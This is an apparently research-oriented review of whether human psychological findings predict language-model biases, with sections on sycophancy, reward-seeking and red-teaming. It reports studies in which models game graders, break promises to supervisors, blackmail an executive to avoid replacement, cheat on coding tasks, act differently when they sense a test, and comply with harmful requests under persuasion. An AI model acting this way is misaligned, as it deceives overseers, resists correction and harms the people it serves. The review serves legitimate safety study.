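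**Framing.** Without the name, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the sure option under both wordings. With the name, it chose that option 99% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. Memory of the textbook figures can't explain why the gap was larger for invented scenarios. The model may have learned the more general rule that participants in framing experiments choose differently when the wording changes, and imitated them. Framing effects don't always depend on the name, since the six conversational models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed large gaps without it.

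The sunk cost effect never appeared, but the scenarios made it easy to avoid by stating that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. The result therefore doesn't extend to Xiao and Yu's search agents, which had no such warning.

Bose also tried to measure a fifth effect, favouritism towards one's own group, but gpt-oss-120B often refused to answer. When the prompt named the experiment and used the original groups, the model refused 24% of the time. Adding a sentence that gave it an agreeable or a disagreeable personality reduced this to about 2%. The refusals initially looked like formatting errors because the program that sorted the answers didn't recognise curly apostrophes. The refusals also undermine the comparison between conditions, since each condition's favouritism score includes only the answers the model gave.

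Bose tested every effect except conformity on only one model, gpt-oss-120B, with a single fixed scenario for each kind of content. Each figure in the table is based on 120 to 160 answers from the same model, so the large number of trials doesn't mean that the findings apply to models in general. Bose also hasn't yet tried a wrong label, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring study. Another useful control would mention Asch without the word "conformity", to keep the reference to the famous experiment but remove the hint about how to behave.

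### Recognising an experiment or a test

Bose's results show that recognising a study can affect a model's answers, but recognition doesn't explain most successful replications. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic studies and ran them on ten models. Paraphrasing the materials or removing identifying details reduced agreement with the human results only slightly. Some models also reproduced studies they didn't recognise and failed to reproduce some they recognised.

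Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *CogGym* that whether a model recognised the source study did not seem to affect how closely it matched people. They gave 50 models 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, including questions about blame, other people's beliefs and how objects move. For experiments in text, the best model's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while answers from one half of the participants explained 93% of the variation in the other half's. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but improvement was much slower than in mathematics or coding.

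These findings are compatible with those of Schröder and colleagues, because a paraphrase changes the words but not the meaning. Human-like results seem to survive new wording fairly well, but they are less reliable when the situation is new, which is when a prediction would be most useful.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested without knowing the particular experiment. Bose cites research in which reasoning models refused more often when they took a prompt for an audit and complied more often when they took it for a hypothetical case. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised that the prompt was unreal. People in experiments also try to guess what the researcher wants, but for models the problem extends beyond psychology experiments. A compliance rate from an obviously artificial prompt could be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use. Rewording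 a famous experiment won't fix this if the new version still looks like a test.

### Many answers from one model are not a population

Psychologists test many people because people differ. Repeated answers from the same model varied so little that Wu and colleagues had to ask the models to estimate the spread of human answers instead.

A model can match people's average reaction without matching the range of reactions. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave several models nine experiments about business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models usually reproduced the effects the original researchers had tested for, but their answers often had the wrong spread and missed the unusual choices some people made. Liu and colleagues found that their models' results tended towards two extremes, while people's results clustered around a single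 peak.

Some findings about groups depend entirely on this variety. In the wisdom-of-crowds effect, the average of many people's guesses is closer to the truth than most individual guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low. If the correct answer is 1,000, three people who guess 700, 1,000 and 1,300 are right on average. Three runs of a model that give 1,190, 1,200 and 1,210 average 1,200, which is no better than a single run. If the model has learned the answer, all three runs give 1,000, and averaging again improves nothing. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Aher and others in which larger models often gave unnaturally accurate answers.

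The false-consensus effect can even appear to reverse. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose asked models for a preference and for the percentage of others who would share it, then compared the estimate with the actual share among repeated runs:

bias = estimated share − actual share

If a model chooses tea in 90% of runs and estimates that 75% of others would do the same, its bias is 75 − 90 = −15 points, and it seems to underestimate how common its preference is. But if only half of a human population prefers tea, the same estimate gives 75 − 50 = +25 points, an overestimate, as is usual in humans. In the actual experiment, the bias was negative in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 points. Bose treats this as an artefact of using copies of one model as the population, and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside group.

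Making a model's answers more varied doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues often brought the spread of a model's answers closer to that of people's answers by adjusting the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. But people answer differently because of their experience, knowledge and circumstances, and random variation doesn't reproduce those differences. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, combining several models didn't reliably improve agreement with people either.

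## Failures explained by how models are trained

The experiments described so far began with a finding about people. Researchers can also begin with a model's training, work out what that training rewarded, and predict where the model will fail when a task demands something else. Some of the failures predicted this way are not known human biases.

### Predicting from next-word prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) takes from the study of animals and people the idea that the problem an animal has to solve explains what it is good at. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored food. A language model mainly has to predict the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected its accuracy to depend on probability even where probability should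 be irrelevant. They predicted that it would do worse when a task is rare in text or when the right answer is an improbable string of words.

One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead. Bayes' rule shows why a next-word predictor might do this:

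P(answer given the cipher) is proportional to P(cipher given the answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the letters, and the second how common it is in text. For a perfect decoder, "own" doesn't fit at all, so it doesn't matter how common it is, but a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives it some chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fit is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", and that their probabilities at the end of this sentence are 0.0001 and 0.5. The products are 0.00009 for "owl" and 0.005 for "own", which is more than 50 times larger. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it. GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences correctly when the answer was probable and 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words.

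A person reading quickly might also mistake "owl" for "own", so this error alone doesn't favour the training account. The effect of rare tasks is better evidence for that account.

| Task | More common version | GPT-4 | Rarer version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Forming acronyms | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
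| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Sorting numbers (both versions common) | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

Anyone who can shift letters by one place can shift them by two, so human psychology gives no reason to expect the result in the first row. The last two rows work like a test of whether frequency moderates the gap in accuracy. Alphabetical order appears in Internet text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common, and the gap nearly vanished for numbers. Frequency doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which was the most common in the text that McCoy and colleagues examined.

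### What reasoning changed

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on the reasoning model o1-preview. It did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It formed 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter ones correctly, though it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the latter. A gap between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with the same letter. Accuracy on the cipher still depended a good deal on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

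McCoy and colleagues consider both results consistent with their approach, because o1 was trained to reason and probably also trained heavily on next-word prediction. That is plausible, but when two kinds of training have opposite effects, researchers can explain almost any result afterwards by citing one or the other, much as they can with labels from human psychology.

### Humanity's First Exam

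The closest evidence for current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The Google researchers collected 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right in 16 attempts, four at each question.

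The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they met the stricter standard for only 86% of families. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, met it for 92.4%. If its errors had been independent, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have let it meet the standard for only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

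These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. "Easy for people" also needs qualifying, because individual raters working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models did on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people answer consistently.

An AI judge classified about 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second judge put the figure at 72%. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score under the strict standard fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

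A catalogue of human biases would have been almost no help in predicting where these errors fall. A list of what people find difficult would have been misleading, because models tended to do worse on the tasks people found easier. Over 19 types of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models struggled to count objects and read text in images, which people found easy. The exact correlation is not reliable, since the human and model figures come from partly different questions, all written to make models fail. Research on human vision might have been more helpful than research on judgement, since 16% of the failures involved objects that were partly hidden or overlapping.

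Next-word prediction doesn't explain the visual errors well either. It gives a reason to expect more trouble with pictures than with text, but no reason to expect particular trouble with keys bunched on a ring. It better explains a smaller group, the 8% of wrong answers in which the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle although the question had changed a key detail. This is the "owl" error on a larger scale, with a familiar answer displacing the correct one. People can make this error too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four raters named a real treaty.

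### Reward-seeking

Besides next-word prediction, a model's training includes reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model grades its answers and good grades are rewarded. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

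Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. Then both copies wrote code, and the researchers compared them:

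grader gap = (share using double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't) − (share using double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. Using opposed preferences matters because, in early trials with a single belief, models inferred that if one party liked a style, the others probably did too.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

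Another version of the experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the job. A late version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and in 9% when it had learned the opposite. An early version broke it in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively.

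The obvious human analogy is a teacher who teaches to the test. It correctly predicts the general direction, that effort shifts towards whatever earns a score, and it suggests checking how the model behaves when nobody is grading. But the training account already implies both, and it makes three further predictions. A model should side with the grader more after further reinforcement learning, should favour graders more than authorities in general, and should side with the grader more strongly if it was trained to cheat on its tasks. The o3 results support the first two predictions. Højmark and colleagues tested the third on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one feature of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

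The analogy could also mislead a tester about what makes the behavior more or less likely. Teachers teach to the test when their pay or their school's reputation depends on the results, so lowering the stakes should help. In these experiments, o3 often followed the grader even though it earned no reward for doing so. However, its written reasoning shows that it sometimes mistook the exercise for graded training, so believing that something is at stake may still matter.

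### Sycophancy, which both approaches predict

Human psychology and the way models are trained both predict sycophancy. People flatter and agree with others to win their favour, especially others who have something to offer, and a model could learn this pattern from human writing. Training for approval could produce the same behaviour without any wish to be liked. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how training picks up and amplifies raters' preference for agreeable answers.

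Some evidence supports this route. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. But the preference may be weaker than this evidence suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of ratings and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating, that ties were common, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate.

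Sycophancy should be present after pretraining if models learn it from human writing, but should appear or grow during preference tuning if they learn it from ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage in three small open models. The table shows their results averaged across the models.

| Type of sycophancy | After pretraining | After imitating example answers | After preference tuning | Final model |
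|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under rebuttal | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or indirect personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase late in training came after preference tuning, when one model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after training on checkable tasks. Nobody rates answers for pleasantness at that stage. Approval therefore can't be the main cause of sycophancy in these three models. It may matter more in commercial assistants, whose developers collect far more feedback from users.

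Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by distinguishing deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from dropping an answer already given because the user objects. They tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants.

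They also separated the influence of a claim from the firmness of the answer. Firmness is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one, and the "push" is how much the claim reduces it. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and B 10%, and a user's suggestion changes these to 50% and 40%:

push = ln(80 ÷ 10) − ln(50 ÷ 40) = 2.08 − 0.22 = 1.86

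The model keeps its answer. A second model that started at 50% and 25% would have a firmness of only 0.69, and the same push would change its answer. Counting changed answers would make the first model look less suggestible, although the claim influenced both equally.

Every base model already deferred to claims. Each also ranked sources in the same order as the assistants built from it, with a professor ahead of an unreliable source. Research on how people respond to expertise predicts that order, but the order is weak evidence of ingratiation, because trusting a professor is sensible and the professor isn't in the conversation to be pleased.

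By contrast, when the user merely said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped its answers more often than its base model did. A wish to please should show most clearly when the objection contains no argument, so these models don't seem to have acquired that wish from human writing. Versions trained only to imitate example answers also gave way more often, so training on ratings wasn't necessary to produce the effect. Yang and colleagues' base models gave way much more often, but they faced rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations.

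When the objection named another answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Asch's experiments showed that people conform less when they are sure, so a tester who relied on this pattern would have expected models to keep their answers about well-known facts. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that stated opinions and objections without content act through distinct sets of attention heads, the components that carry information between words.

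### Leading questions and biased users

Experiments that vary the user's message show how widespread sycophancy is, but most fit both a psychological explanation and one based on training. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, told six models what the user believed about ten topics, then asked a yes-or-no question that either matched the belief or contradicted it. The two versions were balanced, so a model that ignored the belief, or was simply biased towards "no", would agree with the user half the time. The models' answers shifted towards the user's view, even on factual topics. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more so in the first person. A tendency to flatter would explain the first-person effect, but so would training that taught the model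 which answers users reward.

Mirroring is a better test. People who want to be liked often adopt the other person's way of thinking. If models do the same, a user who reasons with a particular bias should bring out that bias in the model. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested this with nine biases in eight older models. Before each decision, the model received no earlier message, a neutral one or a biased one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average strength of bias was 0.35 with no message, 0.44 with a neutral one and 0.40 with a biased one. Most of the other models also became more biased after either kind of message, and biased messages usually didn't increase bias more than neutral ones. A user's bias didn't selectively produce the matching bias in any of the eight models. The messages showed a style of reasoning without asking for agreement, so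 the result counts against mirroring more than against sycophancy in general.

Højmark and colleagues' method could test this more directly. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders penalise agreement and users enjoy it, and teach another copy that graders reward agreement and users dislike it. If the model agrees in order to please the user, the first copy should agree more often. If it agrees in order to score well, the second copy should. If both copies back down equally often, the model has probably just learned that an objection is usually followed by an apology.

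## What separates the predictions that transfer from those that do not

The experiments so far test twelve predictions one could draw from research on people. The table shows how each scores on the four tests. "In part" means the result held only in some models, tasks or conditions, and a dash means there was no human-like effect to measure.

| What people do | Presence | Direction | Size | Moderators | Main evidence |
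|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply more after appeals such as authority or commitment | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested | Meincke and colleagues |
| Give up correct answers when others argue against them | Yes | Yes | Untested | Mostly no: politeness and stated confidence usually work the other way | Huang, Kwak and An |
| Find repeated claims truer | In part: three of four models | Yes | Untested | Untested | Bouleimen and colleagues |
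| Follow a wrong majority | Yes | Yes | No: 13% against 32% | In part: difficulty matters, one ally doesn't | Soffer and colleagues |
| Gamble more when outcomes are losses | Yes, in conversational models | Yes | In part: gaps of 27 to 79 points against 50 | Untested | Chandramouli and Gernand |
| Move estimates towards an arbitrary number | In part: rarely in newer models | Yes | In part: close to human in some older models | Yes: uncertainty | Jhang; Bose |
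| Persist because of past effort | In part: search agents, not written problems | Yes | No: 0 points against 35 in a written problem | No: responsibility has no detectable effect | Xiao and Yu; Bose |
| Judge harmful action worse than harmful inaction | In part: unclear in newer models | Yes | No: often larger | In part: stronger in unclear cases | Cheung and colleagues; Lee and colleagues |
| Agree with survey statements whatever they say | In part: some models have a response bias | No: towards disagreement or "no" | – | – | Braun |
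| Correct biases by thinking slowly | In part | Yes | Untested | Untested | Kraishan |
| Do worse on some tasks when they deliberate | In part: three of six tasks | Yes | Untested | Untested | Liu and colleagues |
| Adopt the thinking style of someone they want to please | No | – | – | – | Weerasekara and colleagues |

Predictions about the direction of an effect transferred best. In ten of 11 rows, when an effect appeared, it was mainly in the same direction as in humans. Size transferred worst, and no row fully passes on it. These rows aren't a random sample, and direction is an easy test because a blind guess would be right half the time. But Cui and colleagues found a similar order when they reran 156 experiments, with main effects holding up better than interactions or effect sizes.

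Human results can also overestimate or underestimate the size of a model's effect. Models conformed less than people and favoured inaction more, so a tester can't predict a model's effect by multiplying the human one by a constant. The effect also varies with the wording of the prompt. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro of 11 biases in eight models, in which wording caused more uncertainty about most biases than random variation between answers did.

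### Imitation, approval and character

The simplest explanation for the human-like results is that models imitate behaviour that is common in human text. If so, the behaviour should already appear in base models, and it should match what people write even when models lack whatever causes the behaviour in humans. Yao and colleagues' base models trusted a professor over an unreliable source before any assistant training, as this account predicts. Imitation could also explain why the direction of an effect transfers better than its size. Human writing often shows people deferring to experts, but it rarely gives the size of the effect in percentage points. Imitation is a poor explanation for how models respond to survey statements, because a model that copied people would lean towards "yes".

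If the failures come from post-training for agreeable or cautious answers, two versions of the same base model should differ according to what their training rewarded. The results on bare objections fit this prediction, since every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues say post-training also causes assistants to favor the first option. Three assistants chose it in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance. But all three had already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show when they acquired the habit. The post-training explanation, like labels from human psychology, can also be made to fit almost any result afterwards, since raters may like either agreement or caution.

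*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters. In pretraining, the model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, don't claim the idea is new.

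Their account predicts that training on an example makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would give that answer. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code that nobody had asked for. In unrelated conversations, the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the training prompts requested insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, so neither copying nor reward for particular answers explains the difference. The difference would make sense if the model infers from unrequested insecure code that the assistant is malicious, and from requested insecure code that it follows instructions.

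Measurements of a model's internal activity support part of this account. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a pattern for each one. These patterns respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose approached dangerous levels, although only the number in the prompt changed.

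The researchers then strengthened and weakened the patterns artificially. In one set of test scenarios, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 read that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The two patterns had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly.

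The expectation that desperate people cut corners correctly predicted the direction of a serious failure, and the experiment manipulated the supposed cause. The resemblance to human desperation is weaker in other respects. A person's desperation can last for hours, but the patterns in the model's activity mostly reflect the passage it is currently processing, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state. The patterns came from pretraining, and post-training changed how strongly they respond. This fits both the character account and a combination of imitation and post-training, so it distinguishes the two explanations less clearly than the insecure-code experiments do.

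Changing the character also tests the character account. Bose added a sentence to some prompts that described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others. When the prompt also named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B stopped conforming, as one would expect of such a person. But its framing effect reversed, and it chose the sure option more often under loss wording than under gain wording. Prospect theory does not link disagreeableness to such a reversal. The model may have taken the added sentence as an instruction to defy the expected result.

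Bose also tested whether the model would return a favour. The model always complied with the request when one sentence gave it an agreeable personality, and almost never did when the sentence made it disagreeable, whether or not anyone had done it a favour first. Personality may strengthen or weaken people's urge to reciprocate, but in the model it overrode any effect of the favour.

The character account is weakest on errors that no plausible human character would make. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 confirming in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then answering "No", then correcting itself. They suggest that the model was trying to combine incompatible ideas about the assistant, as an actor might after receiving contradictory directions. They attribute other strange errors, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, to the limits of the network that simulates the character.

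These explanations are reasonable, but they let the account fit almost any error, because it can attribute failures that look human to the character and all others to the network simulating the character badly. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

### Where the biases enter

The imitation and post-training explanations differ on when a model acquires its biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky tested this by swapping training data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model separately on two sets of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 (originally used for OLMo) and Flan (originally used for T5), a method they call cross-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random settings, because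 chance alone can change a model's biases during training.

They then measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models. If biases come mainly from pretraining, models with the same base should have similar scores whichever examples they were fine-tuned on. If biases come mainly from fine-tuning, models fine-tuned on the same examples should have similar scores.

The researchers compared the two groupings with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models resemble their own group more than the other group. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by base, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction set, and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

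Pretraining mattered more than instruction tuning, but the score of 0.104 is low, and the groups overlapped a good deal. On average, the scores of two models with different bases were about 12% further apart than those of two models with the same base. For instruction sets, the difference was about 4%.

The word "planted" does not quite fit the scores before fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. Most of the cross-tuned versions kept the sign associated with their base model. On this measure, fine-tuning made the bias visible, and the base model largely determined its direction.

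Cheung and colleagues found strong omission and "no" biases in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in its base model, which shows that further training can add a visible bias. This conflicts much less than it seems to with the findings of Itzhak and colleagues, who asked why models that have all had further training differ from one another. Both findings can be true if chatbot training brings out a tendency that the base model already has. The two studies also covered different training, because Itzhak and colleagues' cross-tuned models only imitated example answers, while chatbot training combines several methods.

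Researchers still disagree over the broader claim that fine-tuning makes only minor adjustments to biases. Ge and colleagues found that the reasoning and conversational versions of Olmo-3-7B make clearly different choices under risk, although both come from the same base model. They suspect that the versions diverge in the first stage of post-training, when each is trained to imitate a different set of examples.

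The most likely reason for the different conclusions is that the two projects varied fine-tuning by different amounts. Tulu-2 and Flan both teach a model to follow general instructions, whereas training for mathematical reasoning is a bigger change. Itzhak and colleagues also used a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, which may have limited the effect of fine-tuning, although the Llama 2 and Mistral versions were fully fine-tuned. Researchers could settle the question for moral biases by swapping preference data between base models and then testing the resulting models on Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas.

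### Candidate rules for transfer

A tester facing a new task needs a simpler guide than a theory of training. Three rules seem to fit much of the table, but they come from known results, so they need testing on new cases.

Under the uncertainty rule, human findings transfer when the model is unsure of the answer. Soffer and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which conformity rose with difficulty or uncertainty, and their own results agree. In the experiments by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, models moved towards words close to their own choice but not towards distant ones. Anchoring also fits the rule, as does the preference for "no", which is strongest when a model is nearly undecided.

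Two results are exceptions to the rule. Most of the post-trained models that Yao and colleagues tested gave up firm answers about as readily as loosely held ones when an objection included an alternative answer. And gpt-oss-120B followed a group on line comparisons with obvious answers once the prompt named the experiment. Even where uncertainty makes a human effect appear, the factors that moderate the effect in humans may not moderate it in models. For example, a single ally didn't help the small models resist the group.

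According to the shared-limitation rule, a human effect transfers when the model has the same limitation that causes it in people. The rule did well on deliberation, where it distinguishes between two tasks. Reasoning harmed both people and models on the hidden-grammar task, but did not consistently harm models on the apartment task. The rule may also explain why gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect on written problems. Bose suggests that loss aversion, pride and anticipated regret drive the human effect and may have no counterpart in a model that only reads a description.

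Social influence is a counterexample to the shared-limitation rule. A model has no obligation to return favours and no colleagues whose disapproval it must live with, yet it complied more often after receiving a favour and changed its vote when ballots were named. Extending the rule to cover motives whose effects models might absorb from text would make it predict that almost everything transfers, because human writing records nearly every motive people have.

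Under the reasoning-training rule, human biases survive on tasks that reasoning training does not reward. Leading reasoning models were nearly insensitive to gains and losses when one gamble had the higher expected value, and a program can check which gamble that is. Persuasion still worked on the three reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested. Practice at checkable problems teaches a model little about which requests to refuse.

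There are exceptions in both directions. o1-preview did much worse than a model that answered directly on hidden grammars, even though these have checkable answers. Reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 much closer to neutral between "yes" and "no" on moral dilemmas, which don't have checkable answers. Payne's career scenario had no checkable answer either, and all five models showed the opposite of the risk-taking that prospect theory predicts.

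The reasoning-training rule is probably the best guide to judgement and choice in current reasoning models, and the uncertainty rule is probably the best guide to the effects of group pressure on factual questions. Neither rule works well for requests that models tend to refuse, though Cialdini's list predicted the direction of the effect on those requests for every principle. None of the three rules predicts the size of an effect.

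### "Parahuman" or no simulation

Meincke and colleagues call language models' response to persuasion "parahuman", while Schröder and colleagues argue that the models don't simulate human psychology. These positions are closer than they sound, because both groups attribute a model's behaviour to patterns in its training text, and neither position depends on whether the model has feelings.

Researchers differ partly over what counts as resemblance. For Meincke and colleagues, it is enough that appeals that persuade people also make models more likely to comply. This parahuman standard requires only that an effect appear in models and run in the same direction as in people. Schröder and colleagues use a stricter standard, which also requires a model's answers to change under the same conditions as people's, including when a small edit reverses the meaning of the text. The models that conformed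 to a majority but ignored an ally meet the parahuman standard but fail the stricter one.

But the two sides also disagree on the factual question of whether findings about people will predict what models do in situations unlike those in their training text. Meincke and colleagues regard susceptibility to persuasion as a general property of language models and argue that a century of social psychology applies directly to it. Schröder and colleagues see no reason to expect models to respond as people do once the meaning of a prompt departs from familiar text. Neither side's evidence settles the question, because the persuasion experiments used familiar kinds of appeal and the experiments with edited moral scenarios used models that are now old.

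Researchers could combine the two designs by reversing an appeal with a small edit, for instance by changing "most experts recommend answering this" to "most experts advise against answering this". People should comply less after the second sentence than they would with no mention of experts. If a model complies more, it is responding to the mention of experts rather than to what they advise.

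## What this implies for red-teaming

Red-teaming means searching for a model's failures so that its developer can fix them or guard against them. Missing one can have serious consequences. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models on the Trump administration's orders, because of worries that users could get the models to reveal security flaws in software. Nobody can try every prompt, so a red team has to choose where to look, and research on human psychology could help it choose.

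### How red teams choose what to test

A red team usually starts with a harmful behavior, such as helping someone make a drug, and looks for conditions that make the model more likely to do it. The team can get ideas from past incidents or from specialists in the subject. It can also automate the search by having another model write many test prompts and sort the replies. Or it can use what it knows about the model's training to predict where the model is likely to fail.

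Laboratories and evaluators used several of these approaches in the 2026 work described earlier. OpenAI gave agents hacking exercises, which test a dangerous skill directly. Anthropic tested whether a model would resort to blackmail in a scenario where a company planned to replace it. Apollo Research and OpenAI started from what reinforcement learning rewards and tested whether o3 would side with its grader.

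Psychology adds hypotheses that testers can check just by sending prompts and reading replies, which is useful to outside testers, who often can't see a model's training data or internal activity. For example, *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that added biased prompts to questions in the style of a radiology board exam. The hypotheses came from diagnostic errors that doctors are known to make. In the article, Dr. Arasteh argues that evaluators should measure both what models know and "how easily they can be led astray."

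Psychology also contributes experimental methods, which can be useful even when the human finding doesn't hold for models. Asch's results would have led a tester to expect that one ally protects a model from a wrong majority. Soffer and colleagues found that these results were a poor guide by using Asch's design, adding one dissenter and keeping everything else the same.

### Should laboratories hire social scientists?

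Meincke and colleagues think that AI safety research has largely overlooked social scientists. They write that most of it focuses on technical exploits, such as unusual sequences of tokens, whereas persuasion requires no special expertise and worked on models from three companies. They conclude that the vulnerability is "sociological, not technical." They think researchers need both technical knowledge and the methods of social science to find out when such tendencies appear and how to defend against them.

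The persuasion experiments are good evidence that red teams should test ordinary conversation as well as technical exploits, but weaker evidence that the vulnerability is sociological. Commitment, the most effective of the seven principles, may have worked because an earlier answer set a precedent for the next one, which would be a technical explanation. The study also did not compare red teams with and without social scientists. To measure what social scientists add, a laboratory could give two red teams the same model and the same number of hours, include social scientists in only one, and count the serious failures that each team finds and can reproduce.

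Kraishan is more sceptical about relying on what psychologists know, and calls the list of known human biases "the wrong checklist" for biases that are reliably reversed in models. A reviewer who asks whether a model responds to framing as people do will answer no, and may overlook an equally large shift in the opposite direction.

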